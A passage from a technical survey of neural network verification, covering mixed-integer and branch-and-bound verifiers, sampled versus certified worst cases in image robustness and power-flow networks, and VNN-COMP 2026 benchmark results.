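z ≥ 0, z ≥ y, z ≤ uδ, z ≤ y − l(1 − δ).

If δ = 0, the first and third inequalities force z to be 0, and the second then requires y ≤ 0. If δ = 1, the second and fourth force z = y, and the first requires y ≥ 0. These are exactly the two states of the ReLU. Everything else in the network is linear, so maximising the output is a mixed-integer linear program.

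This encoding gives the triangle if δ can take any value between 0 and 1. The limit uδ rises with δ, while y − l(1 − δ) falls because l is negative, so the largest possible z occurs where the two are equal, at δ = (y − l)/(u − l). Substituting this value gives z ≤ u(y − l)/(u − l), the upper side of the triangle. When a mixed-integer solver uses Land and Doig's method to branch on a fractional δ, it splits that ReLU.

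Tight limits on y matter here too. Some encodings replace both −l and u with the larger of the two. In the example, this raises the relaxed bound on the whole box from 3.965 to 5.525, although both encodings describe the network exactly when δ is a whole number.

### One framework for the existing verifiers

Bunel and colleagues showed that several verifiers that had been described very differently are all forms of branch-and-bound. The verifiers differ in how they choose the next subproblem, split it and bound it.

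| Verifier | Splits on | Source of the bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Reluplex | ReLUs | Linear program with z ≤ u in place of the triangle's upper side |
| Planet | ReLUs | Linear program with the triangle |
| ReluVal | Inputs | Linear functions carried forward through the layers |
| Neurify | ReLUs | Linear program |
| BaBSB | Inputs | Linear program with the triangle, recomputed for each cell |
| BaBSR | ReLUs | Linear program with the triangle, using cheaper limits for the hidden layers |

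Bunel and colleagues built the last two, among other new methods, by combining features of the older ones. On the example's whole box, the relaxation in Reluplex gives a bound of 5.925, while the full triangle gives 3.965.

The framework also covers properties that combine several linear inequalities with "and" and "or". A network can compute the larger of two numbers as ReLU(a − b) + b, and the smaller in a similar way, so a few extra layers can reduce such a property to a single output. The worst-case value of that output determines whether the property holds.

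### Input splits or ReLU splits

The number of inputs strongly affects which kind of split works better. Input splits are simple, because each part is again a box and its bounds are easy to recompute. But halving every edge of a box once produces 2ⁿ cells for n inputs, which is 32 cells for five inputs and a 237-digit number of cells for an image with 784 pixels. The worst-case number of ReLU splits depends instead on how many ReLUs are undecided, and on a narrow box around an image, most may already be fixed.

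Bunel and colleagues compared both approaches on 188 properties of the aircraft collision-avoidance networks, which have 5 inputs and 300 ReLUs. BaBSB, which chooses the input split that it estimates will tighten the bound most, settled 98.4 per cent of the properties within an hour. Reluplex settled 79.3 per cent in two hours, though its linear programming solver was probably slower than BaBSB's.

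The careful choice of which input to split and the tighter bounds contributed more to this success than the type of split. A version that always cut the longest input edge did only slightly better than one that split ReLUs in a fixed order with the same kind of bounds. BaBSB took an average of 1.8 seconds per cell, compared with 1.5 milliseconds for Planet, but needed far fewer cells.

The result changed on networks that classify images of handwritten digits, with 784 inputs and either 1,226 or 4,804 ReLUs. On the easier properties, BaBSR did better than a mixed-integer solver, and BaBSB did much worse. BaBSR can score every undecided ReLU in one backward pass. Another ReLU-splitting method, which solved linear programs to get the tightest limits for every hidden layer, settled none of these properties in 100 seconds. For networks of this size, ReLU splits were therefore useful only with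 bounds that took little computation. On the hardest properties of the smaller network, the mixed-integer solver did slightly better than BaBSR.

But the best method depends on more than the number of inputs. Bunel and colleagues also generated small networks with 5 to 25 inputs in which the neurons of each layer were strongly correlated. The mixed-integer solver did best on these, and the two input-splitting methods did worst. Correlation also made BaBSR's scores less reliable, because they estimate the effect of fixing one ReLU as if the others stayed the same.

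### What remains hard

Reading the weights removes the problem of the hidden bump, but verifying ReLU networks is still NP-complete, so no known algorithm settles every query in polynomial time. The proof translates 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, into a network. In 3-SAT, the task is to decide whether some choice of true and false values for a set of variables satisfies a list of conditions, each of which is met if at least one of three alternatives holds. Each variable becomes one input of the network, so the proof needs networks whose number of inputs grows with the number of variables.

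*Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks* examines what happens when the number of inputs stays fixed and only the number of neurons grows. In a network with one hidden layer, each ReLU switches along a flat surface: a point for one input, a line for two and a plane for three. N such surfaces divide the input space into at most

C(N,0) + C(N,1) + … + C(N,n)

regions, where C(N,k) is the number of ways to choose k of the N surfaces. For fixed n, this number grows only like Nⁿ. An algorithm can list the regions in polynomial time and solve a linear program in each, because the network is linear there.

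With 5 inputs and 50 ReLUs, there are at most about 2.4 million regions, compared with 2⁵⁰ (about 1.1 × 10¹⁵) conceivable patterns. The midpoint grid with five inputs needed 1.4 × 10¹³ points for L = 8.5 and ε = 0.01. Both the region count and the black-box count grow exponentially with the number of inputs. The base for regions is the number of ReLUs instead of L/2ε, so a steeper function or a smaller tolerance does not increase the number of regions.

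The paper proves a similar result for two-level lattice networks, which compute several linear functions, take the minimum within each of several groups, and output the largest minimum. It does not extend the result to deep networks in general. The folded network described earlier has one input and 40 ReLUs but more than a million linear pieces, so listing the pieces can take exponential time even with a single input. Converting it to a two-level lattice network would not avoid the exponential time, because the lattice network would need exponentially more neurons to compute the same function. But a large number of pieces does not prove that every method must be slow, since branch-and-bound can often discard many pieces with one bound.

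### Turning a verifier into an optimiser

Most of these programs only test a threshold, so users need bisection to find a maximum. With the linear bounds and input splits from the table above, the nine bisection queries for the example compute 39 bounds in total. Four of the queries repeat all or most of the same splits of the box around the peak. A single optimising search computes nine bounds and finds the exact maximum.

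Strong and colleagues explain how to change existing verifiers so that one search is enough to find the maximum output, following the families of methods in the survey by Liu and colleagues. Some verifiers compute the exact set of possible outputs as a collection of convex pieces. To find the maximum, such a verifier solves one linear program per piece and takes the highest result. This can be less work than verification, which may need several linear programs per piece if the property has several conditions. A verifier that uses a mixed-integer encoding only needs to drop the condition on the output and maximise the output instead.

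Verifiers that search need a slightly larger change. For each subproblem, the original program reports that the property holds, that it has found a violation, or that the result is inconclusive. The modified program replaces the first two answers with a report that the subproblem cannot exceed the incumbent or that it has found the subproblem's exact maximum. When the search finds an output above the incumbent, it raises the incumbent and continues. Once all ReLUs are fixed, the linear program is exact, so the modified search also ends with the true maximum.

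Strong and colleagues made this change to Marabou, a verifier based on Reluplex, and compared the modified version with bisection using the original Marabou. The test problems involved collision avoidance, aircraft position on a taxiway and handwritten digits. Some required finding the largest output, others the smallest change to an input that causes an error. The integrated search solved more problems than bisection in three of the four sets. Bisection was still faster on some individual problems, and they could not explain why. MIPVerify, a mixed-integer optimiser, solved 86 problems that neither version of Marabou could finish within two hours, while the integrated search solved 36 that neither MIPVerify nor bisection could.

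## Experiments that compare sampled with certified worst cases

Slightly rotating or shifting a photograph can make an image classifier give a wrong answer, even though the photograph looks the same to a person. Each such change is described by an angle, a horizontal shift and a vertical shift. If each of these is limited to a range, the possible changes form a three-dimensional box, which has few enough dimensions for a grid search. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, searched this box using a grid, random samples and gradient steps, and compared how many errors each search found.

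### Rotated and shifted images

They allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees either way and shifts of up to roughly 10 per cent of the image's width. The shift limit was 3 pixels for MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes), and 24 pixels for ImageNet (larger photographs). The grid combined 31 angles, 5 horizontal shifts and 5 vertical shifts, giving 775 transformations per image. An image counted as correct only if the network classified it correctly under every transformation the search tried. As with the polynomial networks, the output to maximise is the highest score of any wrong class minus the score of the right one.

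| Search | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| No transformation | 99.3% | 92.6% | 76.0% |
| One random transformation | 94.2% | 60.9% | 63.4% |
| Gradient search, 200 steps | 79.8% | 62.7% | 63.1% |
| Worst of 10 random transformations | 73.3% | 20.1% | 47.8% |
| Grid of 775 transformations | 26.0% | 2.8% | 31.4% |

The table gives the accuracy of ordinarily trained networks, so a lower number means the search found more errors. The grid found by far the most. Ten random transformations came second on all three datasets, using about 1 per cent as many evaluations as the grid.

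The CIFAR-10 column also gives a rough idea of how the errors are spread across images. If 39 per cent of the transformations fooled the network on every image, only 0.7 per cent of images would survive ten random draws. But 20 per cent survived, so the share of harmful transformations must vary a great deal between images. The grid's advantage comes from images with a small share of harmful transformations. If 5 per cent are harmful, an image survives ten random draws 60 per cent of the time, but about 39 of the 775 grid points would be harmful if the grid sampled the box evenly.

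Searching only rotations or only shifts would have missed some of these errors. On CIFAR-10, the 31 rotations alone reduced accuracy to 24.7 per cent and the 25 combinations of shifts alone to 66.2 per cent, while rotations and shifts together reduced it to 2.8 per cent. Engstrom and colleagues also checked whether the errors arose because rotation pushes parts of the picture out of the frame. They added a black border wide enough to keep the whole picture in view and retrained the networks, but grid accuracy on CIFAR-10 was still only 6.6 per cent.

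### Why gradient search failed

On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, 200 gradient steps did about as well as one random transformation. Engstrom and colleagues plotted the network's loss, which rises as the network gives the right class less probability, against the angle and the horizontal shift. The plots show many low local maxima, where a gradient search stops. The plots for MNIST have fewer local maxima but large flat regions, where the gradient gives almost no direction. The angles at which a network misclassifies an image form several separate intervals, with correct answers in between.

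Gradient search works much better when an attacker may change every pixel slightly than when only three parameters can vary. In experiments with per-pixel changes, different runs tend to reach local maxima with similar values, so it matters little where a run stops. With only three parameters, a run has few directions in which to leave a poor local maximum.

Part of the difference may come from the number of starting points, because the gradient search started from one random transformation while its competitor tried ten. A gradient search that started from the same ten and kept the worst transformation it found would have done at least as well as the competitor. The experiment therefore shows that a single gradient run is unreliable here, but not that gradients are useless.

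A weak search can also rank networks in the wrong order. Engstrom and colleagues tested an MNIST network trained to resist small changes to individual pixels. Under gradient search, its accuracy was 81.2 per cent, slightly better than the ordinary network's 79.8 per cent. Under grid search, its accuracy was 1.2 per cent, compared with 26.0 per cent for the ordinary network.

Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml (2019), in *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness*, found the same weakness in networks trained to withstand rotations and shifts. On one CIFAR-10 network, gradient search lowered accuracy from 91.8 to 89.9 per cent, while grid search lowered it to 69.7 per cent. Gradient search was still useful during training. Networks trained on the transformations it found, with a penalty for changing their answer, reached up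 to 78.9 per cent accuracy under grid search, compared with 58.3 per cent for a network trained on random transformations. Using a full grid in training would be too slow, because training would take hundreds of times as long.

Adaptive black-box search did no better than random draws. Barbany Mayor (2020), in *Affine-Invariant Robust Training*, tried an evolution strategy, which samples near the worst transformation found so far and widens or narrows its search depending on success. It reduced an ordinary MNIST network's accuracy to 37.6 per cent after 10 steps and 37.9 per cent after 100. Ten random draws reduced accuracy to 27.2 per cent, and the 775-point grid reduced it to zero. Barbany Mayor suggests that the strategy's sampling rarely reached the edges of the box, where many of the worst transformations are.

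### A finer grid

The grid result that Engstrom and colleagues treated as the ground truth is only the worst case among 775 points. On CIFAR-10, neighbouring grid points are 2 degrees and 1.5 pixels apart. On ImageNet, the shifts are 12 pixels apart, so an untested image may be 6 pixels from the nearest tested one both horizontally and vertically.

Yang and colleagues compared the smaller grid with a grid of 7,500 transformations (10 shifts along each axis and 75 angles), using three training methods on each of three datasets. Switching to the larger grid lowered accuracy by 0.4 to 0.8 percentage points on SVHN, a set of house numbers from street photographs, and by 1.3 to 2.5 points on CIFAR-10 and the 100-class CIFAR-100. They considered this drop small enough to keep using the smaller grid.

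That is reasonable for comparing training methods, since the ranking of the three methods stayed the same on every dataset, but it is weaker evidence about the worst case. On CIFAR-100, the largest drop was from 35.9 to 33.6 per cent, so at least one in sixteen of the images that had passed the coarse grid failed on the finer one. The true number is probably higher, because some images that failed on the coarse grid may have passed on the fine one. The two grids have few points in common, only 12 if both are evenly spaced and include the limits of the box. Testing both sets of points would find at least as many errors as testing either set alone.

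The check also covered only networks trained to withstand transformations. A small drop from one refinement does not limit the drop from the next, as in the example network, where grids of 5 and 11 points both gave 0.5.

Refining the grid soon takes too much computation as the number of parameters grows. Barbany Mayor added a shear and two scale factors, for a total of six parameters. Five values for each new parameter would have expanded the 775-point grid to 96,875 points per image, so he used random draws instead. A network trained on the worst of ten draws was 75.9 per cent accurate when he tested it with 10 draws per image, but only 39.6 per cent accurate with 100. The first figure was higher mainly because he had searched so little.

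All these accuracies were measured on networks built between 2017 and 2020, so they provide little evidence of how well current classifiers handle rotated photographs. The weaknesses of the search methods depend less on the date, because they result from local maxima and the gaps between samples.

### What a certificate would add for images

Grid accuracy is an upper bound on the true worst-case accuracy, because every error found on the grid is real but the grid may miss others. Certified accuracy, the share of images proven to have no errors anywhere in the box, is a lower bound. None of the three image studies computed certified accuracy, so their results give only an upper bound on the true worst-case accuracy.

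Suppose a model classifies 70 per cent of images correctly at every grid point, and a verifier certifies 50 per cent of the same images. The true worst-case accuracy is then between 50 and 70 per cent. The other 20 per cent pass the grid search but are not certified. For each of these images, either a harmful transformation lies between the grid points, or the image is safe and the verifier's bound is too loose to prove it. Finding out which would take a finer search or a tighter bound for each image.

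Such a certificate can use the methods already described, because the angle and the two shifts determine every pixel. Given a Lipschitz constant that bounds how fast the output changes with these three parameters, the covering argument would turn the grid results into a proven bound on the worst case.

The network's weights can also provide bounds. When an image moves by a fraction of a pixel, the program usually computes each new pixel as a weighted average of four old ones. As long as neither the horizontal nor the vertical shift crosses a whole number of pixels, this average changes linearly with each shift when the other is fixed. Each pixel's highest and lowest values on a cell of shifts are therefore at the cell's four corners, which gives its exact range. Interval bounds can then carry these ranges through the network. Rotation needs an extra calculation of how far each pixel moves.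 Branch-and-bound can split the box along just three inputs, the two shifts and the rotation angle, instead of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image.

### Power flow with known maxima

Researchers have computed both sampled and certified worst cases for neural networks that imitate power-flow calculations. *Learning Optimal Power Flow* used the direct-current approximation, which treats voltage magnitudes as constant, so the flow on each line is a linear function of generation and demand. Because a ReLU network is piecewise linear, the violation of a limit is also piecewise linear, and a mixed-integer linear program (MILP) can encode it exactly.

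Each input was a load that could vary between 60 and 100 per cent of its maximum. For each of seven test systems, the study drew 100,000 samples from this region and trained five networks with three hidden layers of 50 ReLUs. It then compared the largest violation among all the samples with the maximum that the solver found. The solver reduced its optimality gap to zero in every case below.

| Buses | Load inputs | Generator limits: sampled | Generator limits: MILP | Ratio | Line limits: sampled | Line limits: MILP | Ratio |
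|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 3 | 2.5 MW | 2.8 MW | 1.1 | 1.8 MW | 1.9 MW | 1.1 |
| 30 | 21 | 1.7 MW | 3.6 MW | 2.1 | 0.6 MW | 3.1 MW | 4.9 |
| 39 | 21 | 51.9 MW | 270.6 MW | 5.2 | 37.2 MW | 120.0 MW | 3.2 |
| 57 | 42 | 4.2 MW | 23.7 MW | 5.6 | 0 | 0 | – |
| 118 | 99 | 149.4 MW | 997.8 MW | 6.7 | 15.6 MW | 510.8 MW | 32.7 |
| 162 | 113 | 228.0 MW | 1,563.3 MW | 6.9 | 180.0 MW | 974.1 MW | 5.4 |
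| 300 | 199 | 474.5 MW | 3,658.5 MW | 7.7 | 692.7 MW | 3,449.3 MW | 5.0 |

According to the abstract, the differences are up to one order of magnitude, but the largest ratio for line limits is 32.7. On the 118-bus system, the average violation of generator limits in the test samples was 8.2 megawatts, the largest among the 100,000 samples was 149 megawatts, and the MILP maximum was 998 megawatts, almost a quarter of the system's maximum load. On the 57-bus system, neither method found a violation of line limits, but only the solver's result proves that there are none in the input region.

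With three inputs, sampling came close to the maximum. For generator limits, the ratio grew with the number of inputs, and a linear example shows why. Suppose the output is the sum of n loads that vary independently and uniformly over the same range. Its maximum is √(3n) standard deviations above its average, which is 3 for three loads and about 17 for 99. When n is large, the highest of 100,000 samples is typically a little over 4 standard deviations above the average, so with 99 loads it is only about a quarter of the way from the average to the maximum. A trained network is not linear, but its output will behave in much the same way if its worst case requires many loads to be near their limits at once.

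For three of the systems, the researchers kept the networks but shrank the box on which they computed the maximum. Removing a fifth of each load's range at both ends reduced every worst case to less than 20 per cent of its original value, because the worst inputs were at the boundary of the original box. A practical remedy may therefore be to train a network on a larger box than the one on which it will operate.

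However, an input near the boundary is not necessarily bad. With 99 loads, the smaller box fills only about 10⁻²² of the original volume, so almost every random sample has at least one load outside it. The samples still missed the worst cases, which must therefore depend on particular combinations of loads.

The differences were as large for the distance between the network's answer and the optimal one. On the 57-bus system, the largest distance among the samples was 0.5 per cent of a generator's range, while the MILP found 18.6 per cent. This problem is harder because the program must also encode the optimality conditions. For the 162-bus and 300-bus systems, the solver could not close the optimality gap within three hours.

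The reported maxima may not be exact, because the researchers made the programs smaller by fixing every ReLU that was always active or always inactive in the samples, on average 56 per cent of the ReLUs. A fixed ReLU may still switch at an unsampled input. If the program keeps the encoding's other conditions, it excludes such inputs, and the true maximum may be higher than the reported one. The evidence that sampling missed large violations does not depend on the maxima being exact, because running the network on the demand that the solver returns is enough to confirm each violation.

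### Missed maxima and loose bounds

When a certified upper bound is much higher than the sampled maximum, the samples may have missed the true maximum, the bound may be loose, or both. If all the values are positive, the ratio has two factors:

certified / sampled = (true maximum / sampled) × (certified / true maximum).

Only the first factor measures what sampling missed. In the table above, the solver's gap was zero, so the second factor is 1 and the ratio equals the first factor, except for the shortcut with fixed ReLUs. When the gap is not zero, the ratio alone does not determine either factor. Finding an input with a higher output than any sample proves that sampling missed something, and proving a lower upper bound shows that the old bound was loose.

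Chevalier and Chatzivasileiadis (2022), in *Global Performance Guarantees for Neural Network Models of AC Power Flow*, give a clear example of loose bounds. They trained networks to imitate the full alternating-current (AC) equations and looked for the largest error. Because these equations multiply voltages together, a MILP cannot encode the problem exactly, and it becomes a mixed-integer quadratic program, which is much harder to solve. They cite an earlier attempt to find the worst violation of line limits on a 39-bus system, where the solver did not close the gap between its best solution and its bound within five hours.

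They compared two upper bounds on the same error after equal running times. One came from the branch-and-bound search of Gurobi, a commercial solver, and the other from their own method, which replaces both the whole-number variables and the products with a semidefinite relaxation. That relaxation is very loose at first. To tighten it, the method multiplies pairs of valid inequalities to get new valid ones, then adds those that the current solution violates most. It repeats these steps ten times.

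On a 200-bus system, with 399 inputs and 100 ReLUs, Gurobi's bound on the error in active power was between 5.4 and 1,880 times as high as the paper's, depending on the bus. Both are upper bounds on the same maximum, so in the most extreme case Gurobi's bound was at least 1,880 times the true maximum. Comparing a sampled error with Gurobi's bound in that case would have overstated how far sampling fell short of the true maximum by at least the same factor.

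Gurobi sometimes did better than the semidefinite method. On the 118-bus system, its bounds on the error in reactive power were slightly lower on average. For one voltage problem on the 57-bus system, the quadratic part happened to be convex, so Gurobi found the exact maximum quickly. The semidefinite method took almost a hundred times as long to come close to it. Chevalier and Chatzivasileiadis also report numerical difficulties, including trouble getting the semidefinite solver to converge in several tests.

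### AC power flow and training on the bounds

Giraud and colleagues worked on larger AC systems and used the bounds during training. One of their two designs predicts the voltage at every bus and computes the other quantities from these voltages. For each system, they trained a basic version and one with a penalty on the worst case. The penalty was a quick-to-compute upper bound on the violations over the whole box, which gradient steps could lower during training. They then searched for the lowest upper bound on the violations that α,β-CROWN could certify within 100 seconds for the two smaller systems and 300 seconds for the two larger ones.

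The table shows the largest violations of the limits on generators' active power. The unit is a fixed base power, usually 100 megawatts.

| Buses | Basic: 5,000 test samples | Basic: certified | With penalty: 5,000 test samples | With penalty: certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 | 0.10 | 68.89 | 0.30 | 0.73 |
| 118 | 1.21 | 70.98 | 1.48 | 2.32 |
| 300 | 3.80 | 171.85 | 3.70 | 17.20 |
| 793 | 0.75 | 3,820 | 0.76 | 4.66 |

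For the basic network on the 793-bus system, the certified bound is about 5,000 times the sampled maximum. At 100 megawatts per unit, it would be 382,000 megawatts, nearly 29 times the system's total load, so the bound is valid but of no use to an operator. Giraud and colleagues attribute such values mainly to loose relaxations and the time limits, and conclude that verifying the operating limits is impractical for networks trained without the penalty.

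They also present their results as a demonstration that sampling fails to uncover the worst violations. That is likely, but the table cannot prove it, because it does not separate the two factors. The sampled maxima are certainly weak lower limits, because the test loads were strongly correlated, with a coefficient of 0.75, and so tended to rise and fall together. The certificate covers every combination in the box, including those with some loads at their highest and others at their lowest. The search for the certified bound can also find actual violations, and publishing the largest of these would have given a better lower limit.

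The penalty reduced the certified bound for the 793-bus system from 3,820 to 4.66, while the sampled maximum stayed almost the same. The true maximum is between 0.75 and 3,820 for the basic network and between 0.76 and 4.66 for the network trained with the penalty. These ranges overlap, so the penalty may have made the true maximum much lower, or it may only have made the network easier to verify. Proving a real improvement would require a certified bound below the violation already found in the basic network, and the published results contain no such case. The better guarantee is still valuable to an operator, since 4.66 is a proven limit whatever the basic network's true maximum.

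The penalty also reduced some certified violations to zero. On the 57-bus system, the certified violation of line limits fell from 10.96 to zero. On the 118-bus system, the certified violation of generator voltage limits fell from 0.50 to zero for the second design, which predicts only the generators' settings. α,β-CROWN cannot verify that design's line flows because the design needs a separate iterative solver to work out the rest of the system's state.

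Training with the penalty took 42 per cent longer for the voltage network on the largest system. The predicted cost remained close to the optimum, but the balance between supply and demand at individual buses worsened. The share of active load matched at each bus fell from 89.5 to 84.9 per cent on average, and the share of reactive load from 81.7 to 72.0 per cent.

Giraud and colleagues also shrank the box, as the earlier study had done. For the networks that predict generator settings, nearly all the certified violations fell close to zero. For the voltage networks, large violations remained even on very small boxes. The researchers attribute this to the nonlinear formulas that convert voltages into power. They also calculate that on a line with very low impedance, a voltage error of 0.01 units produces a current error of about 50 units.

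Shrinking the box is a simple way to tell a loose bound from a real violation. In the experiments, the smallest box fixes every load at 80 per cent of its maximum. This box is a single point, so evaluating the network once gives the true worst case. If the certified value is higher than the violation at that point, the whole difference is looseness in the bound.

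## How far branch-and-bound scales in benchmarks and controller studies

In the power-flow experiments, α,β-CROWN often reached its time limit with bounds still far too loose to use. The broadest evidence on how often verifiers finish comes from VNN-COMP, a yearly competition whose organisers run many verifiers on the same queries. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on the latest round, which had 13 tools and 30 sets of queries. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that 8 teams competed on 25 sets the year before.

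### Rules and overall results

Each query consists of a network, a property and a time limit. The property describes a region of inputs, usually a box, and the outputs that count as bad. A tool must either prove that no input in the region produces a bad output or return an input that does. The researchers who propose a set of queries also choose its time limits, which should total at most six hours. All tools run on rented machines of equal cost, and each tool's developers choose its settings.

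A tool gains 10 points for a correct answer, loses 150 for a wrong one, and gets zero for no answer. There is no bonus for speed. The organisers then rescale the points so that the best tool on each set gets 100, which gives a set of 12 queries the same weight as a set of 1,080.

Nobody knows the right answer to most queries in advance. If two tools disagree, the organisers settle it by running the network on the input that supposedly violates the property. A tool therefore loses points for a false proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample.

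The main track had 24 sets with 3,373 queries.

| Tool | Proven | Violation found | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 | 208 |
| Vibecheck | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 | 265 |
| PyRAT | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 | 694 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,639 | 998 | 94 | 642 |
| SuperSimple | 544 | 1,007 | 14 | 1,808 |
| SobolBox | 204 (without proof) | 355 | 2 | 2,812 |

The last column combines timeouts, crashes, inconclusive results and sets that a tool did not enter, because the published totals do not separate them. The first four tools use some form of branch-and-bound. The runner-up, Vibecheck, is a new tool that two developers built in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming assistant.

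SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, shows how much is possible without splitting. It searches for a violation with projected gradient descent, then tries linear bounds on the whole region, and stops without an answer if those bounds are inconclusive. It found 85 per cent as many violations as α,β-CROWN but only 27 per cent as many proofs. Gradient search was therefore enough to find most of the violations that any entry found, but most of the proofs needed more than one pass of bounds. Splitting accounts for only part of the difference, because α,β-CROWN also adds extra inequalities to tighten its bounds and uses a mixed-integer solver on some smaller networks.

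### Inputs, network size and difficulty

| Query set | Inputs | Parameters | Queries | α,β-CROWN: proven | α,β-CROWN: violated | Unsolved: α,β-CROWN | Unsolved: Vibecheck | Unsolved: PyRAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-level lattice networks | 2 | 17,000–67 million | 32 | 20 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Aircraft taxiing | 4 | 203,000 | 60 | 59 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu (collision avoidance) | 5 | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
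| Stability of a quadrotor | 6 | 275 | 80 | 68 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 72 |
| Sentence classification | 30 | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 | 0 | 33 |
| AC power flow | 22–402 | 4,000–680,000 | 69 | 62 | 6 | 1 | 3 | 29 |
| CIFAR-100 images | 3,072 | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 | 42 | 81 |
| Small vision transformers | 3,072 | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 | 89 | 130 |
| VGG16 image classifier | about 150,000 | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 |

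The two leading tools answered every query in the sets with up to 30 inputs, but left between a fifth and almost half of the queries unanswered on CIFAR-100 and the vision transformers.

But the number of inputs and the size of the network do not determine the difficulty. VGG16 is by far the largest network and has by far the most inputs, but α,β-CROWN still proved all 18 of its properties, some of which let only a single pixel change. The vision transformers are much smaller than the CIFAR-100 networks but harder to verify, which their proposers attribute to the many kinds of nonlinear operation they contain. The quadrotor set has only six inputs and 275 parameters, yet PyRAT solved just 8 of its 80 queries. These queries check whether a Lyapunov function decreases over parts of the state space, and their time limits average 27 seconds.

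SobolBox provides a direct comparison with sampling. It evaluates the network at Sobol points, which cover a box about as evenly as a grid but without lining up in rows, and then improves the best ones with global and local optimisers. If the highest and lowest outputs it finds are all acceptable, it reports that the property holds, though its developer acknowledges that this is not a proof.

SobolBox works well with few inputs, answering every query correctly for the lattice networks with two inputs and the taxiing network with four. On ACAS Xu, it found 42 of the 47 violations and correctly reported that 115 of the 139 true properties hold. On the sentence classifiers, which have 30 inputs, it found only 203 of 662 violations. This fits the earlier result that the number of points needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

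Sampling was also slower on ACAS Xu. SobolBox usually took about 66 seconds on a machine with 64 virtual processors to report that a property holds. α,β-CROWN usually proved the same property in under three seconds on a machine of equal cost with a graphics processor. On a set of image generators with five inputs, SobolBox gave 19 correct answers and 2 wrong ones, and the penalties for the wrong answers reduced its total to −110 points.

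### ACAS Xu from 2017 to 2026

ACAS Xu consists of 45 networks that advise an aircraft whether and how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has five inputs that describe the aircraft's situation and 300 ReLUs in six layers. Researchers check four properties on all 45 networks and six more on one network each, 186 queries in total.

When Reluplex first checked these properties in 2017, runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. By 2020, the input-splitting method of Bunel and colleagues solved 98.4 per cent of a nearly identical set within an hour per query. In 2026, with a limit of 116 seconds per query, α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT answered all 186 queries, and six other tools answered at least 95 per cent correctly. Eight of the 13 tools failed on one of the hardest queries, which α,β-CROWN solved in 12.9 seconds and Vibecheck in 18.1 seconds.

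Faster hardware explains part of the progress, since most of the leading tools use graphics processors. It is unlikely to explain all of it, because nnenum ran without a graphics processor and also proved all 139 true properties within the limit.

With five inputs, repeated halving soon makes a cell small in every direction. Thirty cuts can halve each input's range six times, to 1/64 of the original. In such a cell, most ReLUs are likely to be fixed, and the relaxations of the rest are tight. With the 3,072 inputs of a CIFAR image, 30 cuts leave at least 3,042 at their full range, so the bounds may hardly improve.

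Even crude bounds can prove many properties if the search splits the inputs. Agate, an unfinished entry in the competition, combined plain interval bounds with input splits and proved 85 of the 139 true ACAS Xu properties. SuperSimple used much tighter linear bounds but no splits and proved 54. Agate still came last because a bug made the counterexamples it returned invalid.

### Cuts that are not parallel to the axes

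Halving one input at a time is inefficient when a ReLU switches along a diagonal. Hjort and Rezine (2026), in *Hyperplane Input Space Cuts for Neural Network Verification*, show this with a network that computes the larger of two inputs between 0 and 1:

max(x, y) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(y − x).

The first ReLU is always active because x is never negative. The second is undecided in every cell that the diagonal x = y passes through. Linear relaxation gives an upper bound of 1.5 on the whole square, although the true maximum is 1. In a square cell of width w at the upper right corner, the bound is 1 + w/2. Repeatedly halving the input ranges brings the bound as close to 1 as the user wants but never proves that the output is at most 1. With a tolerance of 0.01, the search could stop at a cell width of 1/64.

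One cut along the diagonal solves the problem exactly. Above it the network equals y, below it x, and both are at most 1.

A ReLU split makes the same cut, and β-CROWN would handle the resulting triangle with its extra term. Hjort and Rezine's program, DCut, instead rotates the coordinates so that one axis is perpendicular to the cut, then uses small linear programs to enclose the triangle in a box in the new coordinates. That box also contains points outside the triangle, and the bound on it is again 1.5. DCut therefore runs a second pass in the original coordinates with the ReLU now fixed, which gives the exact answer.

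In deeper layers, the input of a ReLU is usually not a linear function of the network's inputs, so DCut has only a lower and an upper linear bound for it. DCut then creates up to three parts: one where the lower bound is positive and the ReLU is active, one where the upper bound is negative and the ReLU is inactive, and one where its state is undecided. Hjort and Rezine do not guarantee that this process ends, because that depends on the quality of the bounds and on which ReLUs the program splits on.

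On the ACAS Xu networks, DCut needed fewer subproblems than ReluVal, which halves one input at a time, in 93.5 per cent of cases. In one case, it proved 17,532 subproblems instead of 621,592, and in another, 64 instead of 33,000. But it was faster in only 11.6 per cent of cases, because it solves linear programs for every cut. As with the refined bounds in ReachLipBnB, the extra work per subproblem usually took more time than it saved by reducing the number of subproblems.

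Even so, more than 90 per cent of the cases took less than 10 seconds, averaging 0.7 seconds, and the slowest took 146 seconds. ReluVal dates from 2018, so the comparison does not show whether diagonal cuts would help a current verifier. Hjort and Rezine suggest combining the cuts with α,β-CROWN or using them only on properties that depend on strong relationships between inputs.

### Controllers in a feedback loop

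A controller's output changes the state of the system, which then becomes the controller's next input. To verify 50 steps, a program has to bound a chain with 50 copies of the network and 50 copies of the equations of motion. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) applies branch-and-bound to this whole chain with a program called CLIPPER. The system may start anywhere in a box of states, small disturbances may act at every step, and CLIPPER must prove that every trajectory reaches a goal region and avoids unsafe states.

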